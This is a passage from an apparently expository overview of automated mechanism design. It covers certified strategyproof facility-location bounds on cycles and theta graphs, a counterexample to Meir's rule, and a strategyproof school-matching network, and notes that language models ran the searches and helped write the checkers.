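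The same bound holds for the whole network if the points are suitable. Whenever a mechanism would place the facility between two neighbouring points, a weighted coin toss can pick one of them instead. On a cycle with an even number of equally spaced points, the distance from any listed point changes linearly between neighbours, so the right weights leave everyone's expected distance unchanged. Every mechanism for the full cycle therefore yields one for the finite problem that is at least as good. Unlike the revenue bounds for auctions, this lower bound needs no correction for types between grid points.

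The table gives some of the certified results. A theta graph has two junctions joined by three separate roads, which here have equal lengths.

| Network | People | Ratio from picking a person at random | Certified lower bound | Certified mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 3 | 1.333 | 1.0591 | 1.10747 |
| Cycle | 4 | 1.500 | 1.0891 | 1.25025 |
| Square loop with a side road | 3 | 1.333 | 1.0497 | 1.13212 |
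| Theta graph | 3 | 1.333 | 1.0782 | 1.2028 |

For three people on a cycle, the best possible ratio lies between 1.0591 and 1.10747. Every strategyproof mechanism therefore sometimes exceeds the minimum total distance by at least 5.9 percent, and the certified mechanism never exceeds it by more than 10.75 percent. The interval for the theta graph is wider, from 1.0782 to 1.2028, which leaves more room for improvement.

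Language models wrote the search procedures behind these results. Rogowski and Dziubiński gave them the mathematical framework and access to the checkers. Claude Opus 5.5 then ran more than 100 experiments, choosing tasks, writing programs and assessing the results, with occasional suggestions from the two researchers. A mistake in the search could waste time but not produce a false certificate, because the checkers examine only the finished mechanism or bound. The results do depend on the checkers being correct, and language models helped write those too. Codex with GPT-6 Astra implemented the mechanism checker from a specification, and Claude developed the lower-bound checker with human guidance.

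An earlier rule proposed by Meir, with a claimed ratio of 7/6, illustrates the value of exact checking. The rule weights each person by the square of the opposite arc's length, subject to a minimum weight. On a cycle of length 8 with people at 0, 3 and 4, the person at 0 can reduce their own expected distance from the facility from 2.897 to 2.879 by reporting 1. When everyone reports honestly, the ratio is 1.181, above the claimed 7/6. Rogowski and Dziubiński conclude that the rule is not strategyproof and does not achieve that ratio.

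In a separate experiment, they ran their own linear program for three people on a cycle, using 4 to 128 evenly spaced points to define the pieces. With 4 points, it recovered Meir's 5/4 rule. With 128 points, the estimated ratio was 1.072288, which would bring the mechanism within about 0.013 of the lower bound. This value is not certified because both the search and the check used rounded arithmetic. Exact checks confirmed the mechanisms for 4, 8, 12 and 16 points after the program converted their coefficients to fractions.

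Every deterministic strategyproof rule that can choose any location belongs to the class, but nobody knows whether the best randomized rule belongs to it too. The certified mechanisms are also hard to interpret. The one for three people on a cycle has 23,400 pieces, and no one has yet found a short formula that describes it.

### Matching students to schools

In school choice, students have preferences over schools, and schools rank students by priority. A matching is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no stable mechanism is strategyproof for both sides. In the deferred acceptance mechanism, students apply in order of preference and schools provisionally keep the applicants with the highest priority. This mechanism is stable and strategyproof for the students.

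Automated searches have made different compromises between stability and strategyproofness. Narasimhan and colleagues learned stable matching rules from examples, but *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (2024) objects that such rules cannot be strategyproof for everyone. Sugano (2025), in *Minimizing Instability in Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism Using A Linear Programming Approach*, requires strategyproofness and minimises instability in small markets. Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, trained networks with penalties for violating either property and found better compromises than they could get by mixing standard mechanisms.

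*MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026) guarantees strategyproofness for students by design. It is a different system from Shen and colleagues' network of the same name, which is for a single buyer. It addresses markets with an overall limit, such as schools that may together admit only a certain number of students beyond their targets. In such markets, a stable matching may not exist. Suppose there are two students and two schools but only one place in total, and each student prefers the school where the other has priority. If either student gets their favourite school, the other has a justified complaint because they have higher priority there. If either student gets their less preferred school, the place is wasted, because that student could move to their favourite without breaking any limit.

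For each student, the network computes the probability that each school is open to that student. Its inputs are the schools' priorities and capacities and the other students' preferences, but never the student's own preferences. The student is then assigned to the school they rank highest among those that turn out to be open. Students can always remain unassigned, so nobody has to accept a school they would rather refuse.

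Suppose a student values school A at 1 and school B at 0.6, and the schools are open with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. An honest ranking gives an expected value of $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.6 = 0.74$. Ranking B first gives $0.8 \cdot 0.6 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.58$. The order matters only when both schools are open, and then the honest ranking gives the student the better one. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring schools that are in the wrong order turns any false ranking into the true one, and no such swap lowers the expected value.

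Training rewards student welfare and penalises exceeding the overall limit. It also penalises two measures of instability, envy and waste. Envy measures how likely lower-priority students are to get places that a student would prefer to their own prospects. Waste measures how much a student would gain from places still available. For both, the program reduces the overall level, the worst case and the differences between students, so that a few students do not bear most of the unavoidable instability.

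Sun and Yokoo tested the network on simulated markets with 10 schools and between 100 and 2,000 students. The schools had target places for 60 percent of the students and could together admit up to 5 percent of the students beyond those targets. The network produced less envy than letting students choose in random order, and less waste than deferred acceptance. Choosing in random order is known to cause envy because it ignores priorities. Deferred acceptance is known to cause waste, and the version in the test did so because it divided the extra places among the schools before using the students' preferences. Sun and Yokoo have not yet compared the network with mechanisms designed for particular kinds of limits.

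In exchange, average student welfare was slightly lower than under either alternative. Training also enforces the capacity limit only through a penalty, which applies to the expected number of students at each school. If 1,000 students each have an independent 6 percent chance of a place at a school with 60 seats, the number given places will typically differ from 60 by 7 or 8. Coordinating the draws could reduce these differences, but Sun and Yokoo acknowledge that a lottery over matchings that all meet the overall limit cannot always reproduce probabilities that meet it on average.
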